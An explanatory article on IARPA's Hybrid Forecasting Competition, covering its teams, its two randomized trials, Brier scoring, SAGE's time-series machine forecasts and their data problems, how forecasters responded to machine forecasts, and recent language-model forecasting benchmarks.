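# IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition: combining human and machine forecasts

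## The program: its aim, teams, rules and scoring

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) was a US intelligence community research program that ran from August 2017 to May 2020. It tested whether people and statistical models together could forecast world events better than a crowd of people alone. Three research teams built online platforms where recruits gave probabilities for elections, missile tests, disease outbreaks, commodity prices and similar events, with some kind of machine help. Independent evaluators compared the results with those of a crowd without that help.

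The competition was built around forecasting questions, which program documents call Individual Forecasting Problems. Each had a deadline, two to five possible answers and a stated source for the correct answer. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019. The question opened in early September 2019, forecasters could revise their probabilities until 29 November, and the answer came from data published by a famine-warning network.

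The sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an agency within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. IARPA pays outside researchers for risky work that might give US intelligence an advantage, usually over three to five years, and employs separate evaluators to measure the results. Seth Goldstein, IARPA's program manager for HFC, presented the idea to prospective bidders in February 2016. His slides (Goldstein 2016, *HFC Proposers' Day*) are the clearest statement of what IARPA wanted and why, although IARPA could still change the plan in its formal call for proposals that September.

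### Crowds and automated prediction before HFC

HFC was meant to combine two lines of work that IARPA had funded separately. One was crowd forecasting. In 2011 the agency launched Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), in which several research groups ran forecasting tournaments on the same questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), a key part of the project's method was to identify unusually skilled individuals, whom it called superforecasters, and give their judgments more weight when combining the crowd's answers. Goldstein put the project's gain over the benchmark methods at more than 50 percent.

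The other line of work was automated. IARPA's Open Source Indicators program used more than 30,000 data feeds to issue daily forecasts of civil unrest, city by city. According to Goldstein, it anticipated 85 percent of the events that occurred, and 70 percent of its warnings were correct. He also cited a CIA task force whose annual forecasts of political instability were about 80 percent accurate two years ahead, and a Defense Department system that made monthly forecasts of insurgency, rebellion and ethnic violence. Each of these covered a narrow range of events for which someone had already assembled data. Human forecasters working as a crowd can attempt almost any question, but each additional question takes more of their time.

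In 2016 there was little evidence that combining human and machine forecasts would do better. In one of Goldstein's examples, averaging polls, economic models and expert predictions cut errors in forecasts of US presidential elections by about 40 percent. In another, two amateur chess players using three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and a supercomputer. He noted that most such research either studied past events or did not concern forecasting. Companies might have had better evidence and kept it private.

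### What counted as a hybrid

IARPA defined hybrid forecasting broadly. It counted people who consult a model's output before forecasting and models that take human forecasts as inputs, but not computers that only combine human forecasts, even with a complex formula.

Goldstein distinguished three kinds of hybrid. A between-question hybrid assigns each type of question to humans or machines, depending on which suits it better. To forecast changes of leadership, it might average expert predictions for partly democratic countries and use a model of historical frequencies for autocracies. A within-question hybrid combines human and machine forecasts for the same question. A composite hybrid uses both approaches. It might show analysts an economic model's estimate for one type of question, let automated traders bet against people in a prediction market for another, and average human and machine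 forecasts for a third.

Goldstein also ruled out proposals for crowd-only aggregation like that in ACE, machine models with no people involved, simple ensembles (plain averages of several forecasts), and techniques for writing forecasting questions. He insisted on human involvement because intelligence agencies would always keep an analyst involved, so a method without one was of little use to them. The exclusion of simple ensembles is harder to interpret, since his own example of a within-question hybrid is a weighted average of economists' forecasts and those of a time-series model. Presumably IARPA did not want to pay for averaging alone.

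As part of the design, IARPA planned 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE. It expected each team to answer at least 70 percent of them and no less than half in any subject. With three times as many questions, a crowd of the same size could give each one only a third as much attention, so teams would have to ration human effort, using people where they added most and leaving the rest largely to machines. Dawson (2017), in *USC ISI Leads IARPA Contract for developing Hybrid Forecasting Systems*, reported a target of at least 500 questions a year by the end of the program.

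*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) used data from the HFC and Good Judgment tournaments to test ways of combining forecasts. It had to drop a few HFC questions because too few people had answered them, a problem that affected none of the Good Judgment questions.

### The teams and their designs

IARPA (2017) announced the program on 18 August 2017. The three contracts went to the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California (USC ISI), to Raytheon BBN Technologies, a research arm of the defense company, and to HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reproduces the agency's full list of subcontractors and names the evaluators: MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government; Good Judgment, Inc., the commercial successor of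 the project that won ACE; and Cultivate Labs, which makes forecasting platforms.

USC ISI called its system SAGE, for Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events. Aram Galstyan led the team, which included partners at Stanford, Fordham, Barnard College and the University of California, Irvine, as well as political scientist Michael Ward's forecasting firm and several independent consultants. SAGE showed forecasters historical data and machine forecasts, which they could follow or ignore, and then combined the human and machine forecasts by formula.

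BBN's partners included Tufts University, the polling company Ipsos, Wright State University's research arm and Lumenogic, a collective-intelligence firm. Raytheon (2018) valued the contract at $14.5 million and described a system designed mainly to make better use of forecasters' time. Search tools, automatically computed indicators and alerts about new information would let each person cover more questions. Other tools would show forecasters the machine's reasoning as well as its results, and the final combined forecast would give more weight to people with a good record.

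HRL Laboratories worked with Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, the University of Houston and Microsoft Research on a system named MATRICS (Machine-aided Analytic Triage with Intelligent Crowd Sourcing). In *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, the team's leaders describe people and algorithms as peers in one crowd, with several algorithms acting much like individual forecasters. Earlier research had found that about 2 percent of a crowd are superforecasters, who forecast exceptionally well, and HRL hoped to learn enough from them to improve the other 98 percent. The leaders saw keeping unpaid volunteers engaged as one of the program's big challenges.

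*Systems and Methods for Forecast Alerts with Programmable Human-Machine Hybrid Ensemble Learning* (Jammalamadaka, Huber and colleagues, 2020), a patent application from HRL's IARPA contract, describes a more exact design. The computer sorts each incoming question into a standard topic and selects the models that suit it. A forecaster then makes three choices for a model: which data to train it on, how to trim that data (which stretch to use and which outliers to discard), and how to set its parameters. The model retrains and displays a new forecast after each change. The system gives each forecaster three credibility weights, one for each choice. When a question resolves, it raises the weights of forecasters whose models came close and lowers the others. It uses these weights to combine the forecasts and triggers an alert if the combined forecast crosses a set threshold. Forecasters in this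 design apply their judgment by helping to build the models, whereas SAGE forecasters typically read a finished machine forecast and then entered their own probabilities.

Neither HRL nor BBN appears to have published accuracy results for its complete system, though some later work from the BBN side covers components. BBN's principal investigator, Lance Ramshaw, co-wrote the chapter *Computer-Supported Collaborative Information Search for Geopolitical Forecasting* (Juvina, Larue and colleagues, 2022), and four of his co-authors also contributed to *Automated Update Tools to Augment the Wisdom of Crowds in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Summerville, Widmer and colleagues, 2024). Almost all public evidence of how well the hybrids performed comes from SAGE, whose members had an obvious interest in the outcome but have released their data.

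### The two trials

The program tested its systems in two randomized trials, one in 2018 and one in 2019. At the start of each, the organizers randomly assigned forecasters to the research teams. In ACE, a team could gain an advantage by finding and keeping exceptional forecasters. Himmelstein and colleagues point out that random assignment prevented this. It also left each team only a few months to learn which of its forecasters were good.

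Goldstein's plan had put the first accuracy test in the program's sixteenth month, but it began less than seven months after the launch. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) dates the first trial from 7 March to 7 September 2018. Himmelstein and colleagues, who also belonged to the SAGE team, describe forecasts on 188 questions between March and November. The September date is probably the official close, because IARPA's public contest on largely the same questions ended that day, and Himmelstein and colleagues give the length of the two seasons as six to eight months. SAGE may have gone on collecting forecasts on questions that were still open.

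The first trial was designed for volunteers, but most of them did not stay. Of the 1,939 people who joined SAGE and completed an entry questionnaire that took 51 minutes on average, 559 made at least one forecast and 326 made five or more. From 2 May the organizers added paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. By early August these workers had supplied about 39,000 of the roughly 47,000 human forecasts that Beger and Ward analyzed. Adding paid workers mid-season complicates comparisons between groups of forecasters.

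For the second trial, from April to November 2019, the organizers hired all the forecasters on Mechanical Turk. SAGE had 547 of them. The evaluators ran the control condition, in which 538 people from the same pool used a separate platform without data charts or machine forecasts. Workers earned $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts, including three updates to earlier forecasts where possible, and could win another $50 to $200 for accuracy. Benjamin and colleagues observe that this scheme favored retention over accuracy and that a different balance would probably have changed the quality of the forecasts. The scheme did solve the attendance problem, as the average SAGE forecaster answered 55 different questions, compared with 14 among the more active volunteers the year before.

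The second trial had 398 questions, more than twice as many as the first, and they stayed open for an average of 87 days, up from 68. The trial lasted eight months, so this was a rate of nearly 600 questions a year, above the range IARPA had planned.

Two rules shaped what the teams could build. The first required each team's system to choose the data and model for each question and tune the settings without human help. Staff could only repair bugs. Sometimes the system had to handle a new data source announced only a couple of hours before forecasters saw the questions. The rule did not apply to the forecasters themselves. Beger and Ward note that a forecaster with the skill to build a model was free to use one, which left room for a design like HRL's.

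The second rule concerned submission slots, parallel streams of daily forecasts in which a team could try different methods of aggregation (combining many forecasts into one). In the second trial, each team had 40 official slots and up to 60 experimental ones. Ten of the official slots were locked for the season, while the team could adjust important settings in the other 30 during the season. Teams had to submit one forecast per question per day in every slot, from the question's publication until it resolved. A team's headline result is the score of its best slot, identified afterward, so it is partly due to luck. The control condition had the same number of slots, which keeps the comparison reasonably fair.

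There was no third trial. IARPA had announced a four-year program, but the research finished in May 2020 after nearly three years, according to its summary page, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. The page lists only Raytheon BBN and USC ISI as prime performers. In February 2020, Mesch (2020) called those two "the finalists" in *It's Not Magic, It's Science*, an article from USC's engineering school. Neither IARPA nor Mesch explains why the program ended early or why HRL is absent.

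### How the program scored forecasts

HFC measured accuracy with the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950. The score is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave an answer and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer proved correct and 0 if it did not. It runs from 0 for complete confidence in the right answer to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong one, so lower is better.

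Suppose a question has two possible answers and a forecaster puts 70 percent on the one that happens. The score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. It would be 0.08 at 80 percent and 0.02 at 90 percent. A forecaster who knows nothing and splits the probability evenly gets 0.5. According to Goldstein, the ACE methods averaged about 0.15, which is the score for putting roughly 72 percent on the correct answer. Scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, however.

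Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who puts 99 percent on the wrong answer scores 1.96, about as much as eleven forecasts that put 70 percent on the right answer. The score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

In the first trial, 85 of the 188 HFC questions had answers in a natural order, such as price ranges, as did 154 of the 398 in the second. The ordinary Brier score ignores that order, so it penalizes a near miss as much as a distant one. The program therefore used an ordinal version for these questions. It splits the ordered list in two at every possible place, computes a two-answer Brier score for each split and averages the results. The table compares two forecasts on a question with three answers, and therefore two splits, when the third answer is correct. Both forecasts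 give that answer 30 percent, but one puts the remaining 70 percent on the neighboring answer and the other puts it on the farthest.

| | 70% on the second answer | 70% on the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cut after the first answer | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cut after the second answer | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ordinal score (average of the cuts) | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary Brier score | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first forecaster was right that the outcome would lie above the lowest range, and the ordinal score gives credit for it.

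A slot received a score for every day a question was open, and its result on that question was the mean of those daily scores. For example, if a two-answer question is open for ten days and a slot gives the correct answer 50 percent for the first five days and 90 percent for the last five, its daily scores are 0.5 and then 0.02, which average 0.26. A slot at 90 percent from the first day would get 0.02. Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, so a good method can gain the most in the early days. A slot that missed a day kept its last forecast, and one that never answered a question received the score of an even split. The overall result was the average across questions, so a two-week question counted as much as one that ran all season.

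### The public challenge

IARPA also opened the contest to outsiders. In January 2018 its parent office announced a Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge with $200,000 in prizes. In ODNI's *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2018), Goldstein describes it as a first attempt to see whether hobbyists could compete with well-funded research teams. Entrants received a live feed of individual human forecasts and could add any data or models. According to the rules in IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge*, each entrant had 25 slots and competed against a baseline that followed the best ACE practice. The baseline kept only the most recent forecasts and weighted people by their past accuracy, how often they updated, and whether they had completed a short training course. It then extremized the average, moving it closer to 0 or 100 percent,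 because averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too cautious.

DigitalDelphi took first place. The runner-up, BEEFERS, won a bonus reserved for entrants who beat both this baseline and the best score of any HFC team, so in 2018 at least one outsider did better than all the funded hybrids. In the questions and answers for the following year's contest, IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2*, IARPA wrote that no method had been significantly better than the ACE-derived benchmark. If so, the margin over the baseline cannot have been large, and the funded teams probably had no clear lead over a well-run crowd in their first season either. Most entrants had just reworked the human forecasts, and only two had used outside data or models, with mixed success. IARPA concluded that accuracy weights, a preference for recent forecasts and extremizing had been "mined to exhaustion".

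The second challenge ran from May to November 2019, with $250,000 in prizes and 304 scored questions. This time IARPA based bonuses on how much entrants beat the crowd baseline, in steps of five percentage points. Only one way of dividing the bonus money matches the published payments, and it implies that the winner, cassandre, beat the baseline by at least 20 percent, the second and third entrants by at least 15, the fourth by at least 10 and the fifth by at least 5.

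## How the machine forecasts were made and how accurate they were

Most of SAGE's machine forecasts came from time-series models, which extend a series of past values, such as daily oil prices, into the future. Because HFC's rules banned hand-tuning, software had to do everything an analyst would normally do between reading a question and giving probabilities for its answers.

### From question text to probabilities

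One question in the first trial asked for the closing price of Brent crude oil on 31 May 2018, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Beger and Ward, who built SAGE's time-series module, write that for such questions, a data platform collected series from many sources and kept them up to date. It compared each question's title with templates the team had written. A match identified the right series and any transformation it needed, such as adding up individual attacks to get a monthly count. If no template matched, forecasters got neither a chart nor a time-series forecast.

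The module then calculated how far the deadline was beyond the last data point, fitted a model to the past values and projected it forward to produce a probability distribution over possible prices. Finally, the software added up the probability within the price range for each answer.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose Brent costs $74 with 21 trading days left, and the software fits a random walk, one of the simplest time-series models. In this model, the price changes by an independent random amount each day, and the central forecast is the latest price. If the daily changes have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of $1.20, the total change over 21 days has a standard deviation of $1.20 × √21, or about $5.50. The forecast for the deadline is a bell curve centered on $74 with that standard deviation. The table also gives the forecast with ten trading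 days left and the price at $79, when the standard deviation is about $3.80.

| Answer | $74, 21 trading days left | $79, 10 trading days left |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $70 | 23% | 1% |
| $70 to $76 | 41% | 21% |
| More than $76, up to $82 | 29% | 57% |
| More than $82 | 7% | 21% |

The random walk belongs to a larger family called ARIMA, for autoregressive integrated moving average. These models usually forecast the change from one period to the next and then add up the changes, which is the "integrated" part. The next change depends on recent changes (the autoregressive part) and on how far the model's recent forecasts missed (the moving-average part). With one term of each kind, the equation is:

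Δyₜ = c + φΔyₜ₋₁ + θeₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here Δyₜ is the change in period t, c is a constant drift and eₜ is the part of the change that the model could not predict. The software estimates c, φ and θ from past data. If φ is 0.3 and the price rose by $2 yesterday, the second term adds 60 cents to today's forecast. If c, φ and θ are all zero, only eₜ remains and the model is a random walk. SAGE used Auto ARIMA, a published procedure that selects the number of terms and whether to model levels or changes.

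SAGE's other main method was exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values, giving steadily less weight to older ones. With a smoothing rate of 0.3, the latest value gets a weight of 30 percent, the one before it 21 percent and the next about 15 percent. Fuller versions also track a trend and a seasonal pattern.

### Questions without a data series

Many questions had no data series that these models could use. In the part of the first trial that Beger and Ward analyzed, 55 of 156 questions had a usable series, and the system produced machine forecasts for 49. In the second trial, about 45 percent of questions had a clear series, according to Benjamin and colleagues.

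For some of the other questions, SAGE offered a base rate, or how often similar events had happened in the past. In *SAGE*, Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a question on whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged national military attack before 1 February 2019. The system translated such questions into CAMEO, a standard set of codes for political events, and looked up the codes in ICEWS, a large database of events taken from news reports. It showed the results in a grid with a row for each type of event, a column for each period and shading for frequency. Hypothetically, matching events in 3 of the past 60 months would suggest a base rate of 5 percent a month. Forecasters still had to judge whether the coded events matched the question closely enough, since a news category for military force covers much more than acknowledged national attacks.

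The team also built models for elections and leaders' resignations, and tools that drew on the answers to similar earlier questions. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the methods that did not use time series either covered very few questions or were inaccurate. The accuracy results for SAGE's machines therefore come mostly from questions about quantities whose past values could be extrapolated.

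### Accuracy in the first trial

Machine forecasts in the first trial had an average Brier score of 0.39 (lower is better), compared with 0.43 for paid workers from Mechanical Turk and 0.32 for volunteers. These averages cover different sets of questions, because people also forecast the 101 questions that had no series. Beger and Ward's more detailed figures allow a closer comparison on the 49 questions with machine forecasts, using only people who saw neither charts nor machine forecasts. On those questions, the paid workers averaged 0.39, the same as the machines, and the volunteers averaged 0.28 over 274 forecasts. This comparison is still rough, because people chose which questions to answer and when.

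The differences between data sources were larger. This table gives average Brier scores for some of them.

| Subject and source | Questions | Machine | Paid workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict events (ACLED), five answers | 4 | 0.371 | 0.554 | 0.790 |
| Killings by Boko Haram in Nigeria | 2 | 0.355 | 0.504 | 0.648 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.231 | 0.321 | 0.517 |
| Conflict events (ACLED), two answers | 7 | 0.611 | 0.533 | 0.396 |
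| World food prices | 3 | 0.386 | 0.220 | 0.121 |
| Oil production (OPEC) | 5 | 0.283 | 0.222 | 0.209 |
| Stock prices | 4 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.223 |

The machines did best on counts of violent events and hacking incidents. Beger and Ward suggest this was because trends in these counts are visible only after adding up individual records, which few forecasters would do by hand. People had the advantage where fresh information was easy to find. The food price index comes out monthly, so a model might produce only one or two different forecasts while a question was open, but a person could follow the news between releases. Some models also used outdated figures because the platform had failed to download new ones.

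The difference in accuracy between the two sets of ACLED questions is hard to explain, since both used the same project's records of political violence and protest. Beger and Ward suspect it came from the step that turned a projected count into probabilities for a yes-or-no answer. Some of these gaps could also be due to chance, since each source had only two to seven questions.

For a question about how much crude oil Iraq would produce in May 2018, SAGE's chart and machine forecasts used the same inaccurate data. The official figures came from OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, which publishes them in monthly PDF reports that SAGE's software could not easily read. The team substituted another source, whose figures were so far off that the chart placed Iraq's production in the wrong answer range.

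Volunteers who saw both the chart and the machine forecast averaged 0.45 on this question (21 forecasts), compared with 0.11 for volunteers who saw neither (five forecasts). These are small samples, and the results for other groups do not fit the idea that the bad data misled people. Volunteers who saw only the wrong chart had the best average, 0.07, also from five forecasts. Paid workers did better with the chart and machine forecast (0.18) than without them (0.35). The machine forecasts averaged 0.25, which was better than their average for the trial, so nobody could have told from their score that the data were wrong.

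### Accuracy in the second trial

For the second trial, the team tried 28 candidate models. It began with Auto ARIMA alone and later settled on a plain average of Auto ARIMA and exponential smoothing. This average slightly outperformed the runner-up method from M4, a large 2018 forecasting contest, and clearly outperformed a recurrent neural network (a more flexible model that learns patterns from sequences). It also took less computing power and was less likely to break.

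The result is in line with M4, which covered 100,000 series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations of mostly statistical models. However, the winner mixed statistical and machine-learning techniques and was close to 10 percent more accurate than the contest's combination benchmark, so added complexity can improve accuracy. SAGE had little chance to find out whether it would do so for its own forecasts, because scores varied so much between questions, and so few questions had resolved in the first months, that the team could not reliably tell its better models from its worse ones.

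Benjamin and colleagues compared people and models on 153 questions. Auto ARIMA and the two-model average were both more accurate than the average human forecast. They were slightly less accurate than the best method for combining human forecasts, applied to people who had seen charts but no machine forecasts. Machines look more competitive here than in the first trial, but this time they were compared only with paid workers, who had been the less accurate group the year before.

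People and machines also tended to do badly on different questions. Across questions, the scores of the two-model average and the best human combination had a correlation of only 0.3. A human forecast could therefore be good where the machine's was poor, which is the main reason to expect that combining them would improve accuracy.

Knowing in advance whether to trust the human or the machine forecast would be better still. Goldstein's between-question hybrid, which sends each question to whichever source suits it, depends on this. The SAGE team looked for question types or data features that favored humans or machines and found no clear pattern. Late in the season it trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to spot machine forecasts that were clearly worse than an even split and those that would beat the human combination. It measured success by AUC, the chance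 that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The random forest reached 0.69 on the first task, which might have supported a filter for likely bad forecasts if the program had continued. It reached 0.60 on the second, which is too close to chance to be much use for assigning questions.

### What went wrong with the data

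Machine forecasts were less accurate than the best combination of human forecasts, partly because a few were very bad. The team traced most of the poor forecasts to the data.

One lesson the team drew was to forecast fewer questions and spend the time saved on quality control. It had tried to produce a machine forecast for as many questions as possible, sometimes with data that only loosely matched the question. Such data tended to yield extreme probabilities, which were occasionally very good but more often very bad.

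The other lesson is to put data quality ahead of the choice of model. Early on, the team concentrated on finding good models, which turned out to be easier than ensuring good data. The OECD and OPEC, for example, revise past figures when they publish new ones, so a series can change after a model has used it. Technical faults in SAGE's own platform also corrupted some of the conflict counts built from ACLED records. Faults in a model are usually visible, but the team often had to rebuild a series by hand from the original source to discover that it was faulty.

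HFC gave short notice of new data sources, which made both problems worse. An agency that forecasts the same few series every month could check its data and tune its models, and might get considerably better results from the same methods.

### Language models as forecasters

Machine forecasting has since improved through language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. By late 2026, the best systems built on them forecast about as well as the best people.

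ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares large language models with superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.202 on HFC's scale. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, the top entry, so there was no good reason in the data to think that it was worse than superforecasters.

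ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are drawn from time series, some of them from two sources that HFC also used, ACLED and the US Federal Reserve's economic database. AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these too, but entrants are given the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, had beaten that price after a correction for the number of tests. An entrant can therefore rank high by staying close to the price, so a high rank is weak evidence of its own judgment.

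The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with superforecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

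Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid this problem because AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In Metaculus's analysis of the spring 2026 season, a team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals over 99 questions, compared with 20 points below in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a gap of 0.26 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

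*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, another contest on the platform. De Neufville works with one of the competing AI firms, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not match the best human forecasters.

The leading systems use language models as part of a process with several steps. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind such specialized systems. Small models without search are much weaker. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested four openly available models on 4,974 questions that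 already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of the four had an error 24.94 percent higher than that of the existing forecasts.

Language models don't need a data series, the requirement that most restricted HFC's machines. They can attempt the election, resignation and military questions that made up much of the program, and they can interpret a question's wording without a template. They can also use news that appears between monthly data releases. The Iraq problem would also be easier to avoid. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, takes screenshots of the web pages that settle a question and passes them to a language model, and a similar system could probably read OPEC's reports directly. Machines still seem to do best on numeric questions. The bot team outscored the professionals on those questions that season and trailed them on the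 other types, though Metaculus warns that the samples are small.

A language model that finds the right report can still base its forecast on a figure that the publisher later revises. It also still takes a long time to learn which forecaster to trust. After 99 questions that both groups answered, Metaculus could conclude only that the bots' true performance was probably between 4.87 points worse than the professionals' and 2.37 points better.

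Language models are harder to test on old data than ARIMA models. With an ARIMA model, a team can hold back the later values, but a language model's training data may include the outcome. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's training data ended, and they acknowledge that even this cannot rule out leaks. The safest test is to forecast questions whose answers nobody knows yet and wait for them to resolve, as HFC's teams had to.

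## What people did when they were shown machine forecasts

SAGE showed people machine forecasts, hoping this would improve their own forecasts before a formula combined the two. To test whether it did, the team randomly assigned people in both trials to different amounts of machine help. The help made little difference to the average person's accuracy, probably because most people stayed close to what they already thought.

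### Charts and machine forecasts in the first trial

In 2018, SAGE had three groups of forecasters. One saw only the question, another also saw a chart of past values if the system had one, and the third saw the chart with a machine forecast. Beger and Ward analyzed almost 47,000 human forecasts and estimated that seeing a chart slightly improved accuracy and seeing a machine forecast slightly reduced it. Both effects were smaller than the accuracy gap between volunteers and paid workers. Together, these factors explained only about 1 percent of the variation in scores.

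This is weak evidence about charts and machine forecasts because the groups differed in other ways. When paid workers joined in May, the organizers put them only in the group with no charts and the group with machine forecasts, so the members of the chart-only group were all volunteers. The statistical analysis adjusted for that, but it could not correct another problem, which appears in the average Brier scores (lower is better).

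| Forecasters | Questions with no data series | Questions with a chart and machine forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, no chart | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Volunteers, chart only | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Volunteers, chart and machine forecast | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Paid workers, no chart | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Paid workers, chart and machine forecast | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Chart-only volunteers beat no-chart volunteers by 0.05 both on questions with a data series and on questions without one. Neither group saw a chart on questions without a data series, so something other than the charts probably caused the gap. Volunteers in the machine-forecast group trailed the no-chart volunteers by 0.04 when they could see a forecast and by 0.07 when they couldn't, so the machine forecasts may have helped a little.

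Beger and Ward concluded that it was unclear why the chart-only group did well. They considered whether charts had taught people to think about past values on other questions too, but the machine-forecast group also saw charts and showed no such benefit. Also, chart-only volunteers who had made only a few forecasts did as well on questions without charts as those who had made many.

The comparison is more reliable for the paid workers, because their two groups were equally accurate on questions without data. The group shown a chart and a machine forecast did only 0.01 better than the no-chart group.

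People gained little from seeing machine forecasts, even very good ones. On the ten questions where the machine did best relative to people, it scored 55 percent better than the average across groups. Volunteers who saw these forecasts still scored 24 percent worse than that average, and paid workers who saw them did no better than paid workers who did not. Following the machine more closely would have helped them much more.

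### Four groups in the second trial

In 2019 the SAGE team divided its paid workers into three groups and compared them with the evaluators' control group. Charts and machine forecasts were available for 177 of the 398 questions. To keep hard questions from dominating the results, the team rescaled each question's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better, so a score of −0.5 is half a standard deviation better than average, and the best quarter of scores fall below the 25th percentile.

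| Group | What people saw | People | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No charts or machine forecasts | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | Charts and news articles | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Model | The same, plus ARIMA forecasts | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Interactive | Charts and forecasts they could adjust | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

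The control group had the best mean and median, so the typical forecaster did no better with machine help. The model group had the best 25th percentile. On questions with charts, its skilled forecasters did better than those in the control group, scoring −0.618 compared with −0.545. The SAGE team concluded that machine forecasts help people who are already good at forecasting, but not average forecasters.

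The advantage is small, at 0.07 standard deviations, and some of it could be because the control group used a different website. The model and data groups shared a website, and the model group did better on all three measures, by 0.01 at the mean, 0.04 at the median and 0.07 at the 25th percentile. That fits the team's conclusion, but the model group's scores were also the most spread out of the four, with unusually bad scores as well as unusually good ones.

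### Algorithm aversion and the interactive tools

The interactive group tested a possible remedy for algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person who performs equally well. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) review earlier experiments in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*. In some, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost more confidence in it than in a person who made the same mistake. In another, forecasters adjusted less toward advice described as statistical than toward the same advice attributed to a human expert.

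Other research had found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can change its output, even slightly. SAGE therefore let the interactive group choose among several models and decide how much past data to train them on. People could also enter the average and spread they expected for the outcome, and the software turned these into probabilities for each answer.

They rarely used any of these options. The interactive group had the best mean of the three SAGE groups, but it did not do well on questions with charts, the ones where the tools could have helped. Its good overall average is therefore weak evidence that the tools helped. Because so few people tried the tools, the experiment also could not show whether more control would have reduced algorithm aversion.

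### How much weight people gave the machine

Abeliuk and colleagues used the first trial to estimate how far people moved toward the machine forecasts. They compared volunteers who saw a chart and a machine forecast with volunteers who saw only the chart. In their model, a person's forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × machine forecast

α is the weight a person gives their own forecast, from 0 (copying the machine) to 1 (ignoring it). The average estimate of α was 0.86, which leaves a weight of 0.14 for the machine's forecast. With those weights, a person who believed an event was 60 percent likely and saw a machine forecast of 80 percent would answer 0.86 × 60 + 0.14 × 80 = 62.8 percent.

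The researchers inferred people's initial beliefs from the chart-only group, because SAGE did not ask people what they believed before showing them the machine forecast. For each question, they calculated the average and spread of the chart-only group's forecasts over periods of a week or more. They then found the α that best explained the forecasts of people who had also seen the machine's. In the example above, if the chart-only group averaged 60 percent and the group that also saw the machine forecast averaged 62.8 percent, the estimated α would be 0.86.

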